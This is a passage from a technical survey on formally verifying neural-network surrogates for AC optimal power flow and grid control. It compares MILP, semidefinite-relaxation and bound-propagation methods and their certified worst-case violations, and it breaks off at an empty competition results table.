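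p = v(1 − v).

A load of 0.16 watts has two solutions, v = 0.2 and v = 0.8. At their midpoint, v = 0.5, the power is 0.25 watts, so the set of solutions is not convex. A lower voltage limit also makes the feasible set nonconvex in an AC grid. Two voltages of magnitude 1 at angles of +30 and −30 degrees both satisfy a lower limit of 0.95, but their average has a magnitude of 0.87 and violates it.

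The quadratic problem that remains after fixing the 0/1 variables may have many local optima. To prove a global bound, the solver must branch on the neurons, split the voltage ranges, and bound the voltage products within each piece.

### Line flows that Gurobi could not bound

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended worst-case guarantees from DC-OPF to AC-OPF. Their networks predict the active and reactive power of each generator from the demands, with every load between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Checking the generator limits is still a MILP, because the networks predict generator power directly. Gurobi solved it for grids with 14, 39, 118 and 162 buses.

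Line flows depend on the voltages, which these networks do not supply to the verifier. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis therefore added the voltages as variables and the AC equations as constraints, and maximised the overload. They found the usual convex relaxations too loose to be useful, so they gave Gurobi the non-convex problem.

Gurobi solved the verification problem only for the 14-bus grid, where the neural network had hidden layers of five neurons. The worst overload for an ordinarily trained network was 38 MVA (megavolt-amperes, a unit that combines active and reactive power), or about 15% of the grid's maximum load. Its worst generator violation was 0.09 MW, so checking generator violations alone would have missed the overload. On the other three grids, Gurobi had not closed the optimality gap after five hours. The smallest of these has 39 buses and 21 loads, and its neural network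 had hidden layers of 20 neurons.

The formulation as printed also fixes the power at every bus, including the slack bus, so it has a solution only for demands at which the predicted generation exactly covers the load and the line losses. If it was implemented this way, the search would skip most of the load range, and 38 MVA would be only a lower bound on the worst case. Letting the slack generator make up the difference would avoid this.

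Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, have since verified AC-OPF proxies for grids of up to 793 buses.

### Comparing a network with the equations it has learned

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite the 39-bus failure and study a more basic problem, in which the network learns the power flow equations themselves. It takes r and s for each bus and predicts the squared voltage magnitude and the power at every bus, as well as the squared current at both ends of every line. An optimiser could use this network in place of the equations.

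The voltages are now inputs, so nobody has to solve for them. The correct value of each output is a known quadratic function xᵀMx of the inputs, and the largest underestimate is

the maximum of xᵀMx − f(x),

where f(x) is the network's prediction for that output. Reversing the signs gives the largest overestimate. With the usual ReLU encoding, the objective is quadratic and all the constraints are linear, apart from the 0/1 variables.

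The input domain contains all voltages within their upper limits for which the predicted powers, voltages and currents lie within the grid's operating limits. The loads can vary by 50% in either direction. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis apply the limits to the predictions because an optimiser that relies on the network would have access only to those. The certificate therefore misses operating points that are within the limits but that the network predicts to be outside them. For example, if a quantity has a limit of 100 and a true value of 95 but the network predicts 103, the search excludes that point despite the error of 8.

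### Sequential Targeted Tightening

Their method, Sequential Targeted Tightening (STT), starts from a very loose convex relaxation and adds constraints where the solution most needs them.

The relaxation replaces each product of two variables (voltages, ReLU outputs or the neurons' 0/1 variables) with a new variable, and these new variables form a matrix. In a true solution, each entry equals the product it replaces, so the matrix has rank one. This rank condition is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix, bordered by a 1 and the original variables, be positive semidefinite. For a single variable v, this means that the variable X that replaces v² must be at least v². The result is a semidefinite program, which a solver can optimise globally.

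Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis also add equations that hold for every ReLU. If a neuron has input z, output y and binary variable a, then a² = a, ay = y and y² = zy, whether the neuron is active or inactive.

Even so, the relaxation may give no finite bound. In the circuit, suppose v is between 0.8 and 1 and a network predicts the power as 0.81 − 0.8v. The true power is v − v², so the overestimate is

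0.81 − 0.8v − (v − v²) = 0.81 − 1.8v + v² = (v − 0.9)²,

which is at most 0.01. In the relaxation, X replaces v² and has no upper limit, so the estimated error has none either.

Sherali-Adams cuts supply the missing limits. If two quantities can't be negative, neither can their product. One can therefore multiply any two of the linear constraints and replace each product of variables by its entry in the matrix. In the circuit, v ≤ 1 and v ≥ −1 give (1 − v)(1 + v) ≥ 0, or X ≤ 1. The bound on the error is then 0.37, at v = 0.8. The constraints v ≥ 0.8 and v ≤ 1 give (v − 0.8)(1 − v) ≥ 0, or

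X ≤ 1.8v − 0.8.

With this cut, the error is at most 0.81 − 1.8v + 1.8v − 0.8 = 0.01, which is exact.

A problem with N linear constraints has N² such products. One line-current problem on the 14-bus grid, with a network of 25 ReLUs, has 398 linear constraints and so 158,404 products, far too many for the solver. STT selects among them as follows:

1. Compute bounds on each neuron's input for the big-M constants.
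2. Solve the relaxation with a few starting cuts, which limit the square of each voltage component and each ReLU output and keep the error bound finite.
3. Evaluate all the other cuts at the solution and find the ones it violates most.
4. Add a fixed number of these cuts and solve again.
5. Repeat until the bound is below an acceptable error or the matrix is close to rank one.

In the circuit, the starting cut X ≤ 1 gives the solution v = 0.8 and X = 1. This solution violates X ≤ 1.8v − 0.8 by 0.36, so the method adds that cut next.

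Adding cuts in rounds helps because enforcing one cut often makes the solution satisfy many others. On the 14-bus problem, adding eight cuts in each of four rounds also made the solution satisfy about 2,500 other cuts it had violated. Adding too many cuts per round slows the solver with unnecessary constraints, while adding too few means solving more semidefinite programs. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis chose the number per round by trial and error.

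Each round gives an upper bound on the true worst error, because the relaxation contains every true solution. Further cuts can only lower this bound, so the method can stop after any round and still give a valid certificate, such as "the network never underestimates this power by more than 0.02". If the bound is too high, the method does not show whether the network's error is large or the relaxation is too loose.

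The certificate also depends on the solver's arithmetic. Network weights differ by orders of magnitude, and multiplying constraints widens these differences. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis call this numerical sensitivity their greatest challenge. They had to loosen the solver's tolerances to 10⁻⁶ and set all weights below 0.001 to zero before verification.

### Tighter than Gurobi, but how tight?

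Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis revised the paper in May 2024 and compared STT with Gurobi 11.0. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs, which learns corrections to a linear approximation of the AC equations. STT ran for ten rounds, and Gurobi then ran on the original problem for the same amount of time. The table gives Gurobi's bound divided by STT's, averaged over the five best-connected buses of each grid, with the range in brackets.

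| Grid | Inputs | ReLUs | Ratio, active power | Mean time (s) | Ratio, reactive power | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 27 | 25 | 37.8 (8.6–89.2) | 16 | 21.2 (2.8–47.3) | 17 |
| 57 buses | 113 | 50 | 46.3 (3.2–107.3) | 128 | 20.8 (2.7–67.4) | 132 |
| 118 buses | 235 | 75 | 7.7 (1.5–18.3) | 319 | 2.5 (1.1–4.6) | 348 |
| 200 buses | 399 | 100 | 3,041 (31–5,008) | 2,007 | 742 (9–1,280) | 1,397 |

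STT's bound was tighter in every case in the table, but the ratio of 3,041 may be due more to how poor Gurobi's bound was than to how good STT's was. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis deliberately leave the size and quality of the bounds out of their analysis, saying that these depend on the training and the intended use. The ratios therefore don't show that the 200-bus network is accurate enough for any particular purpose.

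Each run also covers only one output and one direction of error. The 200-bus network has 1,090 outputs, so a full certificate would take 2,180 runs. At half an hour each, that is about 45 days of computation, although the runs are independent and could be split across many machines.

Gurobi does better when the quadratic term it maximises is concave. This is the case when it looks for the largest overestimate of a squared voltage, because it maximises the prediction minus a sum of squares. Only the neurons' 0/1 variables then make the problem hard. In one such test on the 57-bus grid, Gurobi found the exact answer almost 100 times faster than STT. STT's bound came within 5% of that answer while its matrix was still far from rank one, so waiting for a nearly rank-one matrix could waste many rounds.

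The largest matrix in these tests had 599 rows. The matrix has about two rows for each bus and two for each ReLU, so a 2,000-bus grid would require about 4,000 rows for the buses alone. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis expect significantly larger semidefinite programs to be impractical to solve without other relaxations or ways to exploit the grid's sparse connections.

### Improving the network instead of the relaxation

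In *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees* (2024), Jalving, Eydenberg and colleagues also bound the worst errors of networks that model AC power flow, but they change the training too, by including the physical equations, and prune the network to simplify it. A talk on this work, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Surrogates with Optimization-Based Guarantees* (2021), describes the verification step, which combines a relaxation of the AC equations with a piecewise linear encoding of the ReLUs.

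On grids with 14 and 118 buses, the physics-informed networks were substantially more accurate when training data were limited, and they had better worst-case guarantees. A bound from a relaxation is the network's true worst error plus the slack in the relaxation, so the guarantees could have improved because the networks make smaller worst-case errors or because the verifier can bound those errors more tightly. Pruning may help tighten the bounds.

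STT reduces only the slack and does not change the trained network. The approaches are compatible, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis already use some of the same ideas. They set between 50% and 75% of the weights to zero and build a linear approximation of the physics into the network.

An operator may care more about the consequences of an error than its size. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) study a neural network that decides which lines to switch off in a planned power shutoff. They assess the worst-case load shedding, or unserved demand, that its decisions can cause. Their verification problem has two levels, in which an attacker looks for the worst case and a defender responds.

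### Splitting functions that are curved everywhere

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis said they did not use α,β-CROWN on their problem because it could not handle the non-convex power flow equations directly and because its bounds work best on small boxes of inputs. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) addressed the first limitation in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, extends the search in α,β-CROWN to functions such as sines, squares and products.

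Splitting a ReLU at zero, its only bend, makes it linear on each side, but no split makes a square linear because it is curved everywhere. Zero may also lie outside the range of the squared variable, as it does for a voltage between 0.9 and 1.1.

A split still helps, because a straight line fits a short piece of a curve better than a long one. Between l and u, the curve v² lies below the line that joins its two ends. The gap is largest in the middle, where it equals (u − l)²/4. For v between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest gap is 0.01, and a split at 1 reduces it to 0.0025 in each half.

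For a product xy, with x between lₓ and uₓ and y between l_y and u_y, two upper bounds are

xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y

xy ≤ l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓ·l_y.

They follow from multiplying pairs of limits, as in a Sherali-Adams cut. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, so GenBaB can optimise the weight the way α-CROWN optimises the slope of a ReLU's lower line.

The circuit shows the effect of splitting. Let v be the voltage and c = 1 − v the current, both between 0 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that the power vc is below 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives vc ≤ 1. The two bounds above become vc ≤ v and vc ≤ c, and averaging them gives vc ≤ (v + c)/2 = 0.5, which is still too high to prove the claim.

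Splitting v at 0.5 gives two branches. In the lower branch, the bounds are vc ≤ v and vc ≤ 0.5c. Adding one third of the first to two thirds of the second gives vc ≤ (v + c)/3 = 1/3, and the upper branch gives the same value. The range of c stays the same in this calculation because GenBaB updates only the bounds of the quantity it splits. Splitting c at 0.5 as well lowers the bound to the true maximum, 0.25, in all four branches, which proves the property.

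Writing the power as v − v² instead makes the split unnecessary. The function v² never falls below its tangent at v = 0.5, which is v − 0.25, so the power is at most v − (v − 0.25) = 0.25. The difficulty of a proof can therefore depend on how the engineer writes the equations.

### Choosing where and what to split

GenBaB chooses split points before verification begins. For each kind of function and each of many possible intervals, it finds the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two sides of the split. It stores these points in a table and, during verification, uses the entry for the closest interval. If the table has no valid entry, it splits the interval at its midpoint.

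The best split point for v² is the midpoint, because its curvature is the same everywhere. A sine is nearly straight around zero and bends most near 90 degrees, so its best split point is often off centre. The table is built only once for each model, which took under two minutes for networks with sine activations and about 13 minutes for the slowest model.

When a quantity is an input to several nonlinear functions, GenBaB adds up the areas for all of them. This suits a power grid because the voltage at one bus appears in the equation for every line connected to it, so a single split can tighten the bounds for all of those equations.

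GenBaB chooses which quantity to split by estimating the bound that would follow from each choice. A split changes only the linear bounds on the functions that take the quantity as input. The verifier recomputes those and obtains a linear bound on the output in terms of that quantity. GenBaB then substitutes linear bounds on the quantity in terms of the network's inputs, which it stored during its first pass. This avoids the full calculation, which would pass the output bound back through all the earlier layers. GenBaB enforces the chosen split with multipliers, as β-CROWN does.

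Shi and colleagues compared this rule with a version of BaBSR they had adapted to curved functions. BaBSR stops one layer back and ignores the remaining linear terms. On an image classifier with four layers of 100 sine neurons, the choice of neuron mattered much more than the choice of split point. Of 100 hard queries, α,β-CROWN proved 4 without branching, 9 with the adapted BaBSR rule and splits in the middle, and 56 with the new rule. Adding the table of split points raised this to 60.

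### Results on AC-OPF

Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on an AC-OPF benchmark from the 2023 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues still describe this benchmark in their 2026 report. Each model combines a network that predicts the AC-OPF solution from the demands with a calculation of how far that solution violates the constraints, including the power balance. The verifier has to prove that the worst violation is within a tolerance. It treats both parts as one computation containing ReLUs, sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions), sines, squares and products.

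The benchmark has 23 instances. An attack found a counterexample for one, which left 22 that might be provable.

| Method | Instances proved (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Bound propagation without branching | 16 |
| Splitting ReLUs only, FSB rule | 18 |
| Splitting ReLUs only, GenBaB's rule | 21 |
| GenBaB, splitting all nonlinearities | 22 |

GenBaB resolved the whole benchmark, but splitting the curved functions accounts for only one of the six proofs it added. The other five came from splitting ReLUs, with a better rule for choosing them. Splitting the curved functions may have added few proofs because voltages and angle differences vary little in normal operation, so straight lines already fit the sines and products well. It could help more on a wider operating range. With only 22 instances and no running times, the experiment is also weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large grid.

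These proofs avoid solving the power flow equations, the step that Gurobi could not complete on the 39-bus grid, because the second part of the model only evaluates formulas at the predicted solution. However, the certificate allows the predicted powers and voltages to be slightly inconsistent with each other. In a real grid, the voltages satisfy the equations exactly, so a line or voltage that is just within its limit in the prediction could be outside it in reality.

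### The cost of losing exact linearity

Once β-CROWN has split every unstable ReLU, the problem in each branch is linear, so the search must end. The same argument does not apply to curved functions, because splitting never makes their linear relaxation exact. For a square on the interval [l, u], the relaxation gap of (u − l)²/4 shrinks with every split but never reaches zero.

If a property holds with some margin, sufficiently small pieces can still give a proof. If the margin is 10⁻⁶ and the gap for a single square must be no larger, each interval can be at most 0.002 wide, so a range of 1 needs 500 intervals. If the margin is zero, the search may never end. Branch-and-bound can therefore generally find the worst-case violation only to within a chosen tolerance for the AC equations, whereas it can in principle find the exact value for a ReLU network with linear constraints.

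The tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is small enough for engineering purposes. Grid models often express power as a fraction of 100 MVA, and 10⁻⁶ of that is 100 watts. The number of pieces that branching creates is a more serious problem. Splitting one ReLU removes all of that neuron's relaxation error, but halving the ranges of ten voltages produces 1,024 boxes and still leaves a quarter of the original relaxation gap for each squared voltage.

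## Training AC dispatch networks for smaller worst-case violations

Verifying a trained network shows how bad its predictions can be but doesn't improve them. In *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) put a MILP verifier inside the training process to reduce the worst case as well as the average error.

### Solving a MILP at every training step

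Training minimises a loss by adjusting each weight according to the loss's gradient. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis added the worst generator violation over the whole load range to the loss, so they needed to know how that violation changes with each weight. Solving a MILP does not directly give this gradient, because the 0/1 variables can't change by small amounts.

They therefore solve the MILP first, to find the state of every ReLU at the worst case, and then fix those states. This leaves a linear program, which existing software can differentiate. Suppose a generator has a limit of 50 MW and a network predicts its output as w·max(d − 100, 0), where the demand d is at most 140 MW. With w = 1.5, the MILP finds the worst case at d = 140, where the output is 60 MW and the violation is 10 MW. With the neuron fixed as active, the violation at this demand is 40w − 50, so reducing w by 0.1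 lowers it by 4 MW. A change in the weights can move the worst case elsewhere, so each training step requires solving the MILP again.

The tests used networks with three layers of 15 neurons. For AC-OPF, the worst generator violation fell from 42 MW to zero on a 39-bus grid, from 8,679 to 4,659 MW on a 118-bus grid and from 13,342 to 10,305 MW on a 162-bus grid. The remaining violations on the two larger grids still exceeded each grid's maximum load. Average prediction errors stayed the same or fell slightly. Penalizing violations only on the training samples barely changed the worst case, and increased it on the 118-bus grid.

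Training took one to two hours instead of three to five minutes, although the networks had only 45 ReLUs. The method also covered only generator limits, and its worst-case term adjusted only the last layer's weights. A faster version trains the network normally, then takes a few steps to reduce the worst-case violation, with a penalty on changing the weights that matter most for average accuracy. This added only 10 to 15 minutes and cut the worst-case violation by 20% to 30%, but on the 162-bus grid the violation began to rise again after 25 steps. Neither version is promising for networks with hundreds of unstable neurons, because the time to solve a MILP can grow exponentially with their number. A later paper, *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023), adapts the training data during training instead.

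Bound propagation avoids solving the MILP. A CROWN bound comes from a fixed series of simple operations, so training software can differentiate it as it does the network's output. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud and colleagues included these bounds in the training loss and compared two kinds of network.

### Predicting power or predicting voltages

Both kinds of network take the active and reactive demand at every load as input. The power network, which follows *DeepOPF* (2020), predicts the active power and voltage magnitude of each generator. A conventional power flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. The voltage network, which follows *DeepOPF-V* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2021), predicts the voltage at every bus. Giraud and colleagues express these voltages in rectangular coordinates.

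The circuit from the previous section shows the difference. Its load receives v(1 − v) watts at voltage v. Finding v when the load needs 0.16 watts requires solving an equation, but if a network predicts v, one multiplication gives the power.

On a real grid, a solver typically guesses the voltages, calculates how far the resulting power is from the required values, corrects the guess and repeats. The number of rounds depends on the demand, and no closed formula gives the result. Bound propagation needs a fixed chain of operations to work back through, so it can bound the generator settings that the neural network predicts but not the line currents, the reactive power or the voltages at other buses. It also can't bound the slack generator's actual output, which the solver determines and which caused many of the worst violations under the DC equations.

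When the neural network predicts voltages, the verifier can calculate every constrained quantity directly, because currents are linear in the voltages and power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. To check one line, the verifier uses only the voltages at its two ends and can ignore the other outputs.

However, the voltage network is larger. On the 793-bus grid, it has 1,586 outputs and three hidden layers of 250 neurons, while the power network has 176 outputs and layers of 100 neurons. The voltage network's bounds are also looser because they pass through the grid equations as well as the neurons.

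The third problem is power mismatch. If the network in the circuit example predicts 0.79 volts instead of 0.8, the load receives 0.166 watts, almost 4% more than it needs. In a grid, a generator can absorb such a difference at its own bus, but a bus with only a load has nothing to adjust. Lines with very low reactance make the mismatch worse. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit, where a voltage error of 0.01 per unit causes a current error of about 50 per unit, unless similar errors at the two ends cancel. At nominal voltage, that is 5,000 MVA on the usual 100 MVA base.

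### Certified bounds in the loss function

The loss for ordinary training combines the prediction error on the samples with penalties for breaking limits on those samples. For the voltage network, it also penalises any generation that the predicted voltages imply at buses without a generator. Giraud and colleagues add the certified bounds in stages over 1,000 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

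1. For the first 50 epochs, they train on the ordinary loss alone.
2. From epoch 50, CROWN propagates the whole load range through the network and the current equations. This gives an upper bound on the violation of every voltage and line limit. They average the bounds for each type of limit, multiply them by a weight and add them to the loss.
3. After epoch 300, they add the bounds on each generator's active and reactive power.
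4. Every 50 epochs from then on, they update the ranges of voltage and current that the bounds on power depend on.
5. At epoch 500, they set half of the weights to zero, which also makes the final verification easier.

Power comes last because the linear bounds on products of voltage and current tighten as both ranges shrink. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error in such a bound to a quarter.

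The magnitude of a voltage or current is a square root, √(a² + b²), which their fast CROWN pass does not handle, so they replace the square root with formulas that use only maxima, minima and absolute values. If a and b are positive and a is the larger, a + 0.414b is never below the true magnitude and exceeds it by at most about 8%. For components of 4 and 3, it gives 5.24 instead of 5. A similar formula gives a lower bound.

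Training uses plain CROWN, without optimising the slopes, because it is faster. The bounds may also be slightly out of date between updates. Neither shortcut affects the guarantee, which comes from running α,β-CROWN on the finished network with the original nonlinear equations.

### What the certificates say

α,β-CROWN answers yes-or-no questions, so Giraud and colleagues find the size of a violation by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the verifier has already proved that a violation never exceeds 8. They next ask whether it can exceed 4. If the verifier proves that it can't, 4 becomes the new ceiling and they try 2. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the ceiling stays at 8 and they try a value between 4 and 8, such as 6. The reported figure is the lowest ceiling that the verifier proved, and the true worst case may be much lower.

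They sampled 55,000 load scenarios for each grid, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and used 40,000 of them for training. The table gives the certified ceilings for the full load range, first for ordinary training and then for training with certified bounds. Power is in units of 100 MW or 100 Mvar, and voltage is a fraction of the nominal value. The paper doesn't give a unit for the certified line violations.

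| Grid | Voltage network: active power | Voltage network: reactive power | Voltage network: line current | Voltage network: bus voltage | Power network: active power | Power network: generator voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 2.37 → 1.31 | 1.09 → 0.02 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 6.06 → 1.14 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
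| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 29.73 → 16.50 | 2.33 → 0.10 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.86 → 4.11 | 2.83 → 0.09 |

Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF proxies. Verification here means that each type of limit has a certified ceiling on its violation, not that the networks obey all the limits. For the voltage networks, only one of the 16 ceilings is zero, the one for line currents on the 57-bus grid.

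Some of the other ceilings are still high. On the 793-bus grid, a generator could exceed its active power limit by up to 466 MW, about 3.5% of the grid's nominal load. A voltage could be outside its limits by 35% of the nominal value, whereas grids usually keep voltages within about 10% of nominal. (The paper's text also puts the reduction in active power violations for the power networks at 55% or more, but its own figures give about 45% on the 57- and 300-bus grids.)

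The time limit for each search was 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. Giraud and colleagues do not report how long the searches took. They attribute some of the high ceilings to these limits, so longer searches might lower those ceilings.

The training penalty averages the violation bounds for each type of limit, so a few components can still have large bounds. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the voltage network's violation bounds for generators were below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one was 10.8%. Penalising the largest bound would target that generator directly, though it might make training less stable.

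### Smaller errors or tighter bounds

As with Jalving and colleagues' networks, the ceilings may have fallen because the errors shrank or because the verifier's bounds tightened. The ceiling of 3,820 for the ordinary 793-bus network corresponds to 382,000 MW, 29 times the grid's nominal load, so most of it probably came from loose bounds.

Little is known about how training with certified bounds changed the true worst-case violations. On the 118-bus grid, the voltage network's largest active power violation on the 5,000 test samples was 121 MW after ordinary training and 148 MW after training with certified bounds. Together with the certified upper bounds, these results place the true worst case between 121 and 7,098 MW for the old network and between 148 and 232 MW for the new one. The new range is far narrower, but the worst case may have risen or fallen. The same is true for the other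 grids. For generator power and voltage, none of the new upper bounds is below the old network's largest test violation.

The improvement is still useful because an operator can rely only on proven results, but it does not show that the networks make smaller errors. A search for bad inputs would raise the lower end of these ranges. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, a 2026 study of AC power flow, ran such a search on a 14-bus grid. It met its conditions for an adversarial input by changing the voltage at one bus by only 0.04 per unit from a training point.

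Giraud and colleagues also verified the networks over smaller load ranges. For the power networks, nearly all the ceilings dropped close to zero as the range shrank. For the voltage networks, large violations remained even in very small ranges. They attribute this to loose bounds and the time limits, but actual errors may also contribute, since the 300-bus voltage network had a violation of 370 MW on its test samples.

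### Accuracy, training time and power balance

Training with certified bounds took at most 1% longer for the power networks. The table shows its effect on the voltage networks, again with ordinary training first. Cost accuracy measures how close the cost of the predicted dispatch is to the optimal cost, and mismatch is the share of active demand that the predicted voltages do not match.

| Grid | Training time (hours) | Cost accuracy | Mismatch, whole grid | Mismatch, individual loads |
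|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 1.39 → 1.55 | 97.2% → 97.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 1.3% → 1.6% |
| 118 buses | 1.33 → 1.51 | 99.9% → 98.8% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 1.5% → 1.6% |
| 300 buses | 5.94 → 7.95 | 97.8% → 95.8% | 0.9% → 0.7% | 4.6% → 4.0% |
| 793 buses | 19.88 → 28.32 | 97.4% → 98.8% | 0.8% → 1.3% | 10.5% → 15.1% |

This method added 12% to 42% to training time, whereas the MILP method took at least 12 times as long as ordinary training. The power networks' cost accuracy did not change. Voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional AC-OPF solver. Power networks were only 40 to 140 times faster because they still need the power flow solver.

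The power mismatch is a more serious problem. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the whole grid. They follow Huang and colleagues, who took the figure from a 2004 paper on allocating transmission losses in power pools. Giraud and colleagues write in the text that the global balance stays within this limit. However, the 793-bus network exceeds it after training with certified bounds, with a reactive power mismatch of 2.5%.

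Errors at individual loads can also cancel out in a total for the whole grid. If two loads need 100 MW each and the predicted voltages deliver 110 and 90 MW, the total is correct but each load is off by 10%. On the 793-bus grid, the average mismatch at individual loads rose to 15.1% for active power and from 18.3% to 28.0% for reactive power. Training with the certified bounds may have moved the predicted voltages towards values that are easier to keep within limits but match the demand less closely.

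Training penalises the mismatch, but none of the certificates limits it. The guarantee against line overloads on the 57-bus grid therefore applies to the network's predicted voltages, which correspond to slightly different demands from the real ones. If an operator applies the predicted generator settings, the actual voltages and currents will differ somewhat from the predictions. The competition's AC-OPF benchmark includes power balance among its four properties, but Ladner and colleagues report that its designers set the input range and tolerance partly by testing whether projected gradient descent could easily find a counterexample.

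Recent work suggests that power mismatch is a general weakness of predicting voltages. In *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026) trained four neural power flow models on a 2,224-bus model of Great Britain. Three of them predicted voltage angles much better than a baseline that always gives each bus its average voltage, yet their mean power mismatch was larger than the baseline's. Errors that departed from the usual patterns of voltage across the grid caused far larger mismatches than errors of the same size that followed those patterns.

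Kim and colleagues therefore remove each model's average error and keep only the part of its prediction that fits patterns from the training data, 16 for voltage magnitude and 16 for angle. The second step reduced the mean imbalance by a further 38% to 69%. The largest imbalance at a single bus was still around 500 MVA for at least two of the models, and the method doesn't guarantee a feasible result.

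In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) trained four models on a 500-bus grid, adding copies of the training samples that describe the same grid differently, for instance with the buses in another order. This lowered the 95th percentile of constraint violations in all four models, but every evaluated prediction still violated the AC constraints.

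### Repairing infeasible predictions

Giraud and colleagues argue that the remaining violations of generator limits matter less than voltage and line violations, because an operator can clamp a generator's setting to its limits. A verifier could include this step, as Chen and colleagues' MILP does for a DC-OPF proxy. But if clamping removes 466 MW from one generator, other generators have to supply that power, which changes the line flows.

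Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, clamped the predictions of a neural network for a 118-bus power system to their limits. This removed every limit violation, but the mean error in the power balance equations fell only from 0.049 to 0.040 per unit. Their network has two layers of 50 neurons, and its average excess cost was lower than that of networks with layers of 472. They argue, plausibly, that such small networks would be easier to verify, but they did not run a verifier.

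A power flow solver can restore the power balance, but *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that it may push the slack generator past its capacity. In that paper, running the solver took 466 milliseconds per scenario on a 118-bus grid, which uses up much of the time that a neural network saves.

*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) uses the solver repeatedly to repair a network's dispatch. After each solution, the method measures the violations, calculates how the generator settings affect them, adjusts the settings and solves again, up to 40 times. The paper tests three networks on a 14-bus grid under loads unlike those in training. Two of the networks never produced a feasible dispatch in extreme weather or at light load, but the repair made all 1,000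 cases feasible in each scenario. The repaired networks took about 64 to 70 milliseconds per case on average, compared with 220 for a conventional AC-OPF solver. However, the repair ignores cost, and it isn't guaranteed to succeed within 40 attempts or on a larger grid.

A certificate for the original network doesn't carry over to a dispatch changed by such a repair. Certifying the repaired dispatch would require a proof about the repair's iterations. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for a related problem, in which an iteration uses a network's predictions to calculate the grid's state after an outage. It uses semidefinite programs to bound how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input. If the response is weak enough, the iteration is certain to converge. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for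 certified bounds on the power flow solution itself, which would allow a verifier to check line currents and voltages for power networks too.

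## Neural controllers and grid dynamics

A dispatch network gives one answer, and a verifier bounds the error in that answer. A controller acts again and again on a system that responds. At each step it reads the state x and chooses an action π(x), and the system moves to a new state

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)),

where f is a model of the controlled system, which engineers call the plant. An action that looks harmless at one moment can push the plant into a state from which it doesn't recover. The property to prove therefore concerns whole trajectories, for instance that a voltage never leaves its limits or that the frequency settles after a disturbance.

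### Following sets of states forward

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach one step later. That set becomes the starting point for the next step (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the steps computed.

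Each computed set is usually too large, and the excess can grow from step to step. Let v be the deviation of one bus's voltage from its nominal value, and suppose a controller's action u changes it to v − 0.5u. If the controller chooses u = v, the deviation halves at every step. A verifier that bounds the controller and the plant separately uses only the fact that v and u both lie between −a and a, so its bound on the next deviation is 1.5a. After ten steps, the true deviation is less than 0.001a, but the bound is about 58a.

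Linear bound propagation avoids this error because it expresses u in terms of v, and v − 0.5v is 0.5v. But if the verifier passes only a box from one step to the next, it still loses the relations between state variables. For example, in an undamped oscillation, the joint state of two variables might rotate by 45 degrees at each step and return to its starting point after eight steps. The smallest axis-aligned box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so the computed box widens by that factor at each step and is 16 times too wide after eight.

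Reachability tools therefore use shapes that keep more of these relations, such as Taylor models, which describe a set by polynomials plus an error interval. The tools also split the initial set into smaller pieces.

### The 2026 competition for neural control systems

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such tools performed on 12 benchmarks, none of which is a power system. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the plants have up to 12 state variables. All the tools ran on the same 64-core server. The table shows some of the results.

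| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Tools that verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
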